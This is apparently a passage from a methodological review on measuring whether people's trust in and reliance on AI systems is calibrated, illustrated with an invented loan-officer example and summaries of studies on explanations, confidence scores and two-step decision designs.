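Averaging the signed gaps would hide the damage. The average moves closer to zero, from −6 to +2.5, because under-trust in one model now offsets over-trust in the other. The same thing can happen between people. If half the officers expect the 60% model to be right 40 times in 100 and the other half expect 80, their average is exactly right, although each officer is off by 20. Researchers should therefore calculate the absolute gap for each person and each system before averaging.

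Discrimination is not enough either. Officers who gave the two models 40 and 22 would also have a discrimination of 18, but they would be badly under-trusting both. Discrimination can also be too high. The models really differ by 30 points, so an officer who gave them 95 and 20, a gap of 75, would have overreacted to the difference.

Most earlier research measured only discrimination. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers from 1992 to 2023 and found that the most common method was to check whether a more reliable system got higher trust scores than a less reliable one. They advise against simply comparing groups in this way, because it cannot reveal over-trust or under-trust. Some papers correlated trust with capability, which has a similar weakness, because the correlation stays the same if everyone's trust is 20 points too high. Eighteen papers compared people's behaviour with the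 ideal behaviour, which measures reliance.

The review also excluded studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but gave no information on how good the system was. Criteria like this ruled out many healthcare studies, leaving only two papers from medicine. Across the 96 papers, people generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, though some studies found that people trusted poor systems too much and good ones too little. The results for explanations were mixed. In one study, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable.

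A more recent experiment illustrates how little can be concluded about calibration when people trust one model more than another. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested a method that maps a whole dataset, marks where a model is uncertain, and adds individual examples. One hundred people saw these maps and examples for two models that recognise handwritten digits. On a scale from 1 (most trust) to 6 (least trust), they gave an average of 2.9 to the model with less uncertainty on its map and 3.5 to the other. Newen and colleagues conclude that the method supports trust calibration, although they consider it "practically unattainable" to verify that trust and trustworthiness are identical.

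The two models had the same stated accuracy, so the pictures probably caused the difference. But the pictures were also the participants' only evidence that one model was worse, and participants might have followed misleading pictures just as readily. It is also unclear whether pictures are better than plain numbers. In another part of the study, all 196 participants compared two models using only accuracy percentages, and their ratings differed by almost as much (0.58 points, against 0.60 with the pictures). However, these were different models, and no group rated the second pair without pictures.

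### Whether trust and accuracy share a scale

The invented example works because officers expressed their trust as the number of outputs they expected to be correct. Most trust questionnaires don't measure trust this way. Wischnewski and colleagues argue that trust and capability lie on different underlying scales, so researchers cannot compare them directly.

Converting a questionnaire trust score to a percentage involves an arbitrary choice. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4 becomes 75% if the lowest answer counts as zero, and 80% if the researcher divides by five. For a model that is right 77% of the time, the first conversion indicates under-trust and the second indicates over-trust.

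Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) ran into this problem in *CRiDiT*, with a chatbot that monitored trust during use. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. After each step, the software scored the person's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness from 0 to 1, and labelled any difference above a small threshold as over-trust or under-trust. The chatbot's starting score was 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The participants' starting scores came from a questionnaire and averaged 0.658.

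All 15 people were therefore labelled as "under-trust" before typing anything, even though they had rated themselves as fairly willing to trust the chatbot (5.0 out of 7). With the intended thresholds, 103 of the 144 recorded steps counted as miscalibrated. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the two scores to be comparable, so these labels are weak evidence of whether anyone's trust was wrong. They suggest starting from evidence about the specific task, or attaching no label until enough evidence exists.

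Asking people to estimate how often the system is right solves the problem of units, but it measures a belief, which is only part of trust. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about a system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A loan officer might be well calibrated, correctly expecting a model to be right 90 times in 100, and still be uneasy about using it because each of the ten errors could cause someone to lose a home.

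The bank can use both kinds of question if it analyses the answers separately. It can calculate signed and absolute gaps from estimates of accuracy, and use questionnaire scores to measure discrimination, which only requires officers to rate both models on the same scale.

### Trust in a system and trust in a single output

To measure whether officers can tell a model's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, researchers ask them to rate each output, usually by giving the probability that it is correct, and apply two formulas to the ratings.

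For the *expected calibration error*, they sort the ratings into groups of similar size, such as 70 to 80 and 80 to 90. Within each group they take the difference between the average rating and the percentage of outputs that were right. They then average these differences, giving more weight to groups with more ratings:

error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |average ratingₘ − percentage rightₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of ratings in group m and N is the total. The other measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct output got a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties usually counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

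Calibration error alone can rank an officer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones above an officer who can. In a hypothetical example, officers H and J each rate ten outputs, eight of which are right. H rates every output 80, which gives a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5. J rates the eight right outputs 60 and the two wrong ones 40, which gives a calibration error of 40 points but an AUC of 1. J could catch both mistakes by rechecking every output rated below 50.

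The names of these measures can be misleading. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which examines people's judgements of cell images, uses "reliability" for a version of calibration error that squares the differences. Zero is the best possible score on this measure, but it would be the worst for a questionnaire's reliability.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied both formulas to answers from three language models, since replaced by newer ones. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's AUC was about 0.6. The models' internal confidence, which participants did not see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. So the models had useful information about which answers were wrong,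 but their explanations mostly failed to convey it.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their discrimination. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Both calibration and discrimination improved when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, though, perhaps because most knew too little about the subjects to improve on a doubtful answer.

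An earlier experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), likewise found that people trusted a model more in high-confidence cases when they could see its confidence score, while explanations of individual predictions had no such effect. But confidence scores have limits. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of language models' confidence signals at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Unless loan officers know something the model does not, a confidence score of that quality will not let them catch most of its errors without also rejecting a lot of good advice.

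These studies used fixed formats. In an open conversation, people can ask follow-up questions and learn more about a system's competence, but the system also has more chances to persuade them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that how repeated natural conversations affect calibration was still unknown.

### Five introductions to a skin-cancer model

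*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with several benchmarks at once. In October 2025, each of 418 people in the UK, balanced by age, sex and region, judged 15 predictions by a model that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. For each case they saw the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data, and a saliency map. They then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The tenth of participants who estimated accuracy best could earn a bonus.

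Ventura and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five introductions. The table shows each group's average trust, which combines the trust and trustworthiness sliders.

| Introduction | Example predictions | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | None | 67 |
| Positive examples | Two confident ones | 70 |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident ones | 71 |
| Full disclosure | One of each | 71 |
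| Limitations | One of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image can change the prediction | 73 |

Ventura and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant to one of five packages of 15 cases, which differed in how often and in what ways the model was wrong. They calculated how far each participant's trust was from six benchmarks, including the model's overall accuracy, which they had told participants, and its accuracy on the cases that participant saw.

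They conclude that only the disclosure of limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. "Reliably" is generous. The limitations group differed from the low-information group on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. On a 30-item trust questionnaire at the end, the difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for how trusting people had been beforehand. (The questionnaire is called the Trust in AI Scale, but it is not the 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues.)

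It is also doubtful that the disclosure itself made the difference, because the limitations group had also seen two examples that the low-information group had not. The fairer comparison is with the full-disclosure group, whose introduction differed only in leaving out the demonstration. That difference was small and could be due to chance. Surprisingly, people who learned about the model's weaknesses trusted it slightly more than people who learned least. They may have appreciated the candour or felt better informed. Whether a rise from 67 to 73 is an improvement depends on whether the benchmark is above or below those figures.

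The packages explained 31% of the variation in how far people's case-by-case trust was from the benchmarks, on average, and the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but most of that 31% could arise even if nobody did. If everyone rated their trust at 70, people whose package was 70% accurate would have a gap of 0 and people whose package was 50% accurate would have a gap of 20, so the package would explain all the variation in the gaps. The trust ratings themselves are better evidence of whether participants noticed, and the packages explained only 6% of the variation in those.

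The study found no steady improvement with experience. Trust fell slightly over the 15 cases in one analysis, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included the introductions. Ventura and colleagues could not reliably estimate how calibration changed over time. Participants also had little chance to learn because the study did not show them the correct diagnoses. Similarly, there is little reason to expect a loan officer's trust to become better calibrated if the officer never finds out which borrowers defaulted.

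The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Participants may not have seen a difference between the three, or by the tenth case they may have stopped trying to distinguish them. Either way, asking all three questions after every case adds little. Estimated accuracy is the best one to keep because it has the same units as the benchmark.

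### Choosing the benchmark

In all five groups, average case-by-case trust was statistically indistinguishable from the model's accuracy on the cases participants had seen. Ventura and colleagues suspect that this match was a coincidence rather than good calibration. Averages can also match when trust is often far too high or far too low.

The same trust can be too high by one benchmark and too low by another. For example, a model might examine 100 skin lesions, ten of which are melanomas, and flag six of the melanomas along with four harmless moles. Its accuracy is 92%, but its recall, the share of melanomas it finds, is 60%. Someone whose trust is 75 out of 100 under-trusts the model by 17 points if accuracy is the benchmark and over-trusts it by 15 if recall is. A patient who wants to know whether a "harmless" result is safe to rely on needs a third measure, the share of those results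 that are correct, which is 86 out of 90, or 96%.

Researchers can find the right benchmark by working out what people are meant to trust the system to do, then asking participants about that directly. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) likewise defines trustworthiness in relation to a particular task. A language model's score on a general knowledge test, which Ding and colleagues used as a starting point, is a poor guide to how well it analyses an employment dispute.

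Researchers also have to choose whether to compare trust with the system's general record or with its record on the cases in the study. Ventura and colleagues deliberately included unusual cases, such as predictions where the melanoma score looked decisive but the reliability score was low, so the packages did not represent the model's ordinary work. A participant who believed the stated overall accuracy could look miscalibrated when judged against the 15 cases in a package. Small packages also make some benchmarks crude, since one more miss in a package with only five melanomas lowers recall by 20 percentage points. The record on the study's cases is the fairer benchmark for testing whether people learn from what they see, but the general record matters more for how they will use the system afterwards.

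Fairness is the hardest benchmark to use. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviews research in which explanations made an algorithm seem less fair when they helped people see that it distributed benefits unevenly, and fairer when they helped people see that it distributed them equally. Good explanations should produce both changes, but the first would count as a failure in a study that defined success as higher fairness ratings. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues tested four types of explanation on more than 160 online workers and found that some may be better at exposing unfairness throughout a model and others at exposing unfair treatment in particular cases.

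These studies show whether perceived fairness moves in the right direction, but not how far it should move. No single number measures how fair a system is, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The bank can still choose one explicit definition, such as equal accuracy for salaried and self-employed applicants, and compare the accuracy gap officers expect between the two groups with the actual gap.

The bank should name its main benchmark before collecting any data. Ventura and colleagues compared three measures of trust with each of six benchmarks and published all 18 results. A vendor with the same data could choose the one comparison in which trust happened to match the benchmark and advertise that its explanations produce calibrated trust.

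## Measuring whether people rely on the system when they should

A loan officer may know exactly how often a model is right and still follow its advice on applications where it is wrong. Reliance is what the officer does with the advice, and it is appropriate when the officer follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice because they can tell the two apart. Researchers can observe the officer's behaviour directly, but it is harder to work out how much the advice influenced the decision.

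### Deciding twice

In a one-step study, participants see a case together with the AI's advice and then decide. If a loan officer agrees with the model's "will repay" label, the label may have changed the officer's mind, or the officer may have reached the same conclusion without it.

The two-step procedure separates these cases. The officer judges the file alone, sees the model's advice and then decides again, so the researcher knows when the officer and the model disagreed and whether the officer switched to the model's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 had two or more steps. Four had a one-step version, often alongside other experiments in the same paper.

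Asking people for a first decision before they see advice can change the behaviour under study, because it can make them think harder, a technique known as cognitive forcing. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw an algorithm's estimate from the start, and others made their own prediction first. The two groups were similarly accurate, but people who predicted first followed the algorithm at closer to the ideal rate, though they were slightly worse at choosing which of its recommendations to follow. A bank whose officers see the model's score as soon as they open a file therefore can't assume that results from tests with a first decision apply to them. It could test some officers without asking for a first decision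 and compare the accuracy of their final decisions with that of officers who were asked for one.

### Three ways of scoring a decision

In a two-step test with yes-or-no questions, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Raees and Papangelis list the label each pattern gets under three views of reliance. The last column of the table below adds an invented example in which loan officers make 200 judgements about whether past borrowers repaid. The bank knows who repaid because it granted these loans.

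| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 36 |
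| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 90 |

The traditional view ignores the first decision, so it also works for one-step studies. Ten of the 22 experiments use it. Another ten use the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It scores only the four patterns where the first decision and the advice disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) adopts this view because, without an initial disagreement, the final decision is not a clear sign of reliance.

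The dominance view, from Cabitza and colleagues (2023), labels all eight patterns by whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. Only two experiments use it. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the dominance view measures this influence with odds ratios instead of proportions. Its labels are easy to misread, since "beneficial over-reliance" means someone rightly gave up a wrong answer.

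The views differ most over the first row, where the officer and the model made the same mistake. Under the traditional view, this is over-reliance, even though the officer was wrong before seeing any advice. The appropriateness view leaves these cases out, which is fairer to the officer but hides any harm the advice did by discouraging a second look at the file.

### The two ratios of the appropriateness view

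*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined. In words, they are:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

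In the example, the model is right in 150 of the 200 cases. The officers' initial answer was wrong in 60 of those, and they switched to the model's answer in 36, so their relative AI reliance is 36/60, or 0.60. Their initial answer was right in 30 of the 50 cases the model got wrong, and they kept it in 18, so their relative self-reliance is 18/30, also 0.60. In the other 110 cases, the officers and the model agreed from the start, and nobody changed their answer. The table adds four simpler measures.

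| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 158 of 200 final decisions | 79% |
| Switching | 48 of 90 initial disagreements | 53% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 54 of 90 | 60% |
| Final accuracy | 144 of 200 | 72% |

The 79% agreement overstates how much the officers relied on the model, because they had already agreed with it in 110 of those 158 cases. The advice raised their accuracy by 12 percentage points, from 60% on their own to 72%, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the model. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone, so the officers' reliance was not appropriate by that standard.

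"Over-reliance" has no agreed denominator, so a vendor could report 10% and a critic 64% for the same decisions. The traditional view counts every wrong recommendation that matched the final decision, which is 32 of 50, or 64%. A narrower count includes only the 12 times an officer switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one. That is 40% of the 30 cases where such a switch could have happened, or 10% of the 120 cases where the officer was first right. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same 12 by all 90 disagreements, which gives 13%.

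### Luck and discernment

Either ratio can be high even if an officer can't tell good advice from bad. An officer who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0, and an officer who never switches has the reverse. An officer who tosses a coin scores about 0.5 on both. In each case the ratios add up to 1, because the officer switches equally often whether the model is right or wrong. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is therefore a simple measure of discernment. In the example it is 0.20, since the officers switched in 60% of the disagreements where the model was right and 40% of those where it was wrong.

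An intervention can improve decisions without making people better at telling when the model is wrong. If an explanation makes these officers switch to the model's answer ten percentage points more often in every kind of disagreement, relative AI reliance rises to 0.70, relative self-reliance falls to 0.50, and final accuracy rises from 72% to 73.5%. The officers are no better at spotting the model's mistakes, and they would do worse if they behaved the same way with a poorer model.

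*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on advice that draws on several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was right. According to the paper, the gain should not be read as evidence that explanations help people distinguish right advice from wrong advice.

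### The effects of explanations and forced deliberation

Schemmer and colleagues found much the same in their experiment with hotel reviews. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. This result gives little support to the hope that explanations will protect people from a system's errors.

The wider evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis selected their 22 experiments from 729 search results, and they classify the effects on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. The positive influences include forced deliberation, second opinions and explanations that set out a logical deduction. Explanations based on examples or feature importance had no effect, nor did showing the AI's uncertainty. However, most of these classifications rest on only one to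 three experiments. The tally can't show how often attempts to help people backfire, because the negative influences also include difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system, which aren't attempts to help.

Effort may explain some of the differences. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking advice against the value of being right. They are more likely to check whether an email to their boss sounds unprofessional than whether an AI has correctly judged the mood of a tweet. By that reasoning, an explanation helps when it makes mistakes easier to find, and a list of weights may not do that for a loan officer with 60 files waiting.

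None of this transfers easily to a bank. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly online workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Someone who has never assessed a loan has little basis for overruling a model, so experiments with novices may understate how often professionals catch its errors. They may also miss the opposite problem of professionals being too sure of themselves.

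### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by a language model. In the study, 208 people assessed an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, including one that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. Each person saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read only a sentence restating the verdict and score. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was right about four of the eight claims.

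| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Uncertainty explained | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Everyone | 73% | 36% | 38 points |

People could evidently tell good verdicts from bad ones to some extent, but explanations had no detectable effect on this ability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis submitted in July 2026 that includes the same study, adds a separate test of over-reliance and finds no significant difference between the groups. Warren and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small one could still exist.

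Reading the documents probably made up for the missing explanations. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations may therefore have saved people some reading without making them more gullible. The study can't show what explanations would do when people have nothing to check them against.

This was a one-step design, so the two ratios cannot be calculated from it. "Do more research" is also a milder choice than overruling the AI, and it required no extra work from participants, whereas a working fact-checker would have to spend time on it. Warren and colleagues chose this question because people in their pilot, who had to say whether each claim was true or false, concentrated on the documents and neglected the AI. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones,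 but the certainty score did not indicate which verdicts were right in this set of claims, because the researchers had paired high and low certainty equally with right and wrong verdicts.

### Delegation and adoption in a quiz

People also rely on AI when they let it act before seeing its output. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both this kind of delegation and the more usual decision to adopt or reject a visible answer. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with 16 AI agents. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

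In the first kind of round, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer by itself. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question, but the team could mute the AI beforehand. Over 387 such questions, the researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. Together these teams gained 79% of what a team with perfect foresight could have gained, although 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal. These figures depend on guesses about whether a person would have answered a question that the AI got wrong first.

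The second kind of round used the two-step procedure. A team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. Across 1,440 decisions, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better of the two AI answers would have produced 77.6%. No team answered twice without AI, so some of the gain may have come from discussing the question again. That part is probably small, because teams found a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had first given in only 5.5% of cases.

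Signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently were the best predictors that its answer was right, but teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, however, so the difference may have arisen because clues were easier for the AI to cite when the question was easy.

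### Small denominators

Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to take up a right AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. Both rates are low, but most of the cases behind them were easy. Teams were right at first in 666 cases and switched to a wrong answer in 11. At least one AI agreed with the team's right answer in 604 of the 666 cases. In the other 62, where neither AI agreed, teams switched to a wrong answer 8 times, or 12.9%.

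A problem concentrated in one type of case is also hard to see from the 3.9%. When one AI was right and the other repeated the team's wrong answer, teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which is plausible, but the figure comes from only 31 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 79%. The cases in this breakdown also add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions reported, so even the larger percentages are approximate.

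Neither error rate covers a team that drops its wrong first answer but then picks the wrong AI. By the formula that Gor and colleagues give, under-reliance means sticking with a wrong first answer when an AI has the right one, and this team changed its answer. It can't count as over-relying either, because its first answer was wrong. Two-step measures designed for one adviser need an extra category for this mistake when there are two advisers.

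The invented example has the same shortage of cases. Its relative self-reliance of 0.60 comes from 30 cases, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.42 and 0.75, and the uncertainty is greater if most of the cases come from a few officers. An officer who judged 20 files would have, on average, three in which their first answer was right and the model was wrong. About one officer in 25 would have none, so their relative self-reliance would be undefined. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a model that is right 95% of the time makes only ten errors in 200 files.

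Researchers often solve this by adding errors, as Warren and colleagues did when they made half the verdicts wrong. But people who see a system fail that often may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The bank would do better to keep the error rate realistic and test more files, even though that takes longer.

### Putting a price on mistakes

The ratios treat all errors as equal. Suppose that lending to someone who defaults costs the bank €5,000 and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it €500. The officers in the example rejected right advice 24 times and gave in to wrong advice 12 times. If all this advice was "will default", rejecting right advice cost €120,000 and giving in to wrong advice cost €6,000. If it was all "will repay", the costs were €12,000 and €60,000. Both ratios are 0.60 in either case. An applicant would weigh the errors differently from the bank,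 so choosing the weights is partly an ethical decision.

Guo and colleagues measure reliance by its effect on the value of decisions. They define the level of reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level that a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose. They divide the shortfall in decision value into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

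The calculation for the 200 loans is simple if every right decision is worth the same:

1. Always following the model gets 75% right, which is the baseline because officers alone get only 60%.
2. Resolving all 90 disagreements correctly would get 90% right, so good teamwork could add at most 15 points to the baseline.
3. The officers followed the model in 48 disagreements. If they had picked those 48 perfectly, they would have got 84% right.
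4. They actually got 72% right. They therefore lost 6 points by following the model too rarely and 12 by following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues divide these losses by the 15 points that teamwork could add, which gives 0.4 and 0.8. The officers followed the model in 53% of disagreements, below the ideal level of 67%, and would have done better by following it every time. Yet the traditional measures, a 64% rate of over-reliance and a 16% rate of under-reliance (24 of 150), suggest that they followed it too readily. Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in published experiments, where people do worse than the AI alone but most of their errors count as over-reliance.

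The division can change what a designer should do next. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law-school admission questions, people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations brought no clear improvement, and the researchers suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more, so telling them to be more sceptical in general would hardly have helped.

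The method can also show that an experiment was unsuitable from the start. In Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfect combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. Such a study can't show whether explanations help people and AI complement each other.

The benchmark is the weak point, because no officer has the hindsight needed to get all 90 disagreements right. Guo and colleagues therefore treat such figures as an upper limit. They also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group, and their conclusions held under both methods. A bank should report both limits, because an officer should not be blamed for failing to foresee a borrower's sudden illness. Scoring decisions by their outcome has the same fault, since it counts a reasonable decision to follow a very accurate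 model as an error whenever the model is wrong.

The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't fit a case where an officer would lend €10,000, the model suggests €20,000 and the officer settles on €14,000. Researchers use weight of advice for such cases. Here it is 0.4, because the officer moved 40% of the way towards the model's suggestion. It measures how much the advice influenced the officer, but not whether the officer should have followed it to that extent.

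### What reliance reveals about trust

Reliance is weak evidence of trust because it also depends on how much people trust themselves. In the quiz, teams that were confident in a wrong answer failed to adopt a right AI answer in 16.9% of cases, while unsure teams failed in 1.1%. Both drew on the same pool of AI agents, so the gap need not reflect a difference in trust in the AI. Similarly, an officer who seldom switches may trust the model highly but trust their own judgement even more.

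Rules and incentives also affect how often officers follow the model. If the bank required a written justification for every decision to overrule it, officers would probably follow it more, whatever they thought of the model. If the bank disciplined officers for bad loans but never for wrongful refusals, they might follow the model only when it warned against a loan.

Warren and colleagues measured both trust and reliance, and report a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust scores and how often they used the AI's verdict. That would leave about 82% of the variation in reliance unexplained. Even this link is doubtful, because they also report negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). For all four figures to be right, the groups would have to differ greatly in both trust and reliance, and the study found no such differences. The thesis repeats the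 figures but calls the trust questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance". If that is what it measures, the study compared how much people said they relied on the AI with how much they did, and did not measure trust.

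## Combining the measures in one study and reading the result

If transparency, scrutability and trust rose and fell together, the bank could measure one and infer the other two. Several studies have asked the same people about all three.

### Whether the three standards come apart in data

Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, ran an early test with Tintarev and Masthoff's seven aims. They asked 240 people which films they liked and disliked. Crowd workers then picked a film for each person and wrote an explanation to serve one of the aims. For scrutability, the workers were told to highlight any assumptions so that the reader could correct them. Other workers voted for the best explanations, and 107 of the original participants rated the winners on all seven aims, using one positive and one negative statement per aim.

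All seven ratings were at least moderately correlated. Trust was closely correlated with persuasiveness, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency, while transparency and scrutability were somewhat less correlated with these five and with each other. Balog and Radlinski suggest that satisfaction, scrutability and transparency may together give the most complete picture. The bank can't use that shortlist because it leaves out trust, and none of the seven ratings measures whether trust is calibrated.

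Scrutability may also be less distinct than it looks, because noise in its scores may explain part of its apparent difference from the other scales. Its two statements had the lowest alpha, 0.67, compared with 0.80 for transparency and 0.86 for persuasiveness. The highest correlation to expect between two scales is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.73 for scrutability and transparency.

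It is also doubtful that the scrutability statements measured scrutability. When people saw one film at a time, explanations written for scrutability scored 2.77 out of 4 on these statements, while those written for transparency scored 3.15. A plot summary from a search engine scored 2.98, although it contained no assumptions about the reader to correct. The transparency statements worked better, since the plot summary scored lowest on them.

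Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021), in *Input or Output*, used nearly the same positive statements for transparency and scrutability. Their 31 participants, all with scientific publications, tried a system that recommends tweets. They rated three explanations of the system's profile of their interests and three of its recommendations, with each set increasing in detail. Transparency and trust followed the same pattern. Both were highest with the most detailed explanation of the profile and the middle explanation of the recommendations.

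Scrutability ratings did not change reliably, yet some participants commented that a heatmap helped them find the errors behind unwanted recommendations. The mismatch may come from the wording of the scrutability statement, which was about whether the explanation let people give feedback. A person can spot an error without having anywhere to report it. With one statement and 31 people, the study could also have missed a real difference.

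Nobody seems to have replicated this result independently. Chatti and colleagues (2022), in *Is More Always Better?*, evidently reanalysed the same people, since they describe a sample with the same size, sex ratio, average age and completion time. They found that ratings, including those for scrutability, depended on personal traits. But six of the 42 combinations of trait and aim they tested were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, had a much larger sample of 326 but left scrutability out.

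By contrast, a recent experiment found that scrutability ratings correlated closely with ratings of other qualities. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people rated film explanations on six qualities. The scrutability item stated that the explanation would help to identify wrong recommendations. Participants had to judge this for an imaginary viewer whose taste they knew from three films, and they disagreed about scrutability more than about any other quality. Their favourite explanations came from a language model that had no information about the viewer or the recommender and made up its reasons. Fourteen language models also rated the explanations, but their scrutability ratings were largely unrelated to their other ratings, so a researcher who used them in place of people would have drawn the opposite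 conclusion.

These studies tested whether people's opinions differ from one standard to another, and this seems to depend on how the questions are worded. People's performance clearly does differ between standards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the people who could best predict a model were no better at catching its errors, and the students tested by Kyriacou and colleagues all approved of a feature that many of them could not use. The bank therefore has to measure each standard separately, mainly with tasks.

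### Specification, participants and the AI

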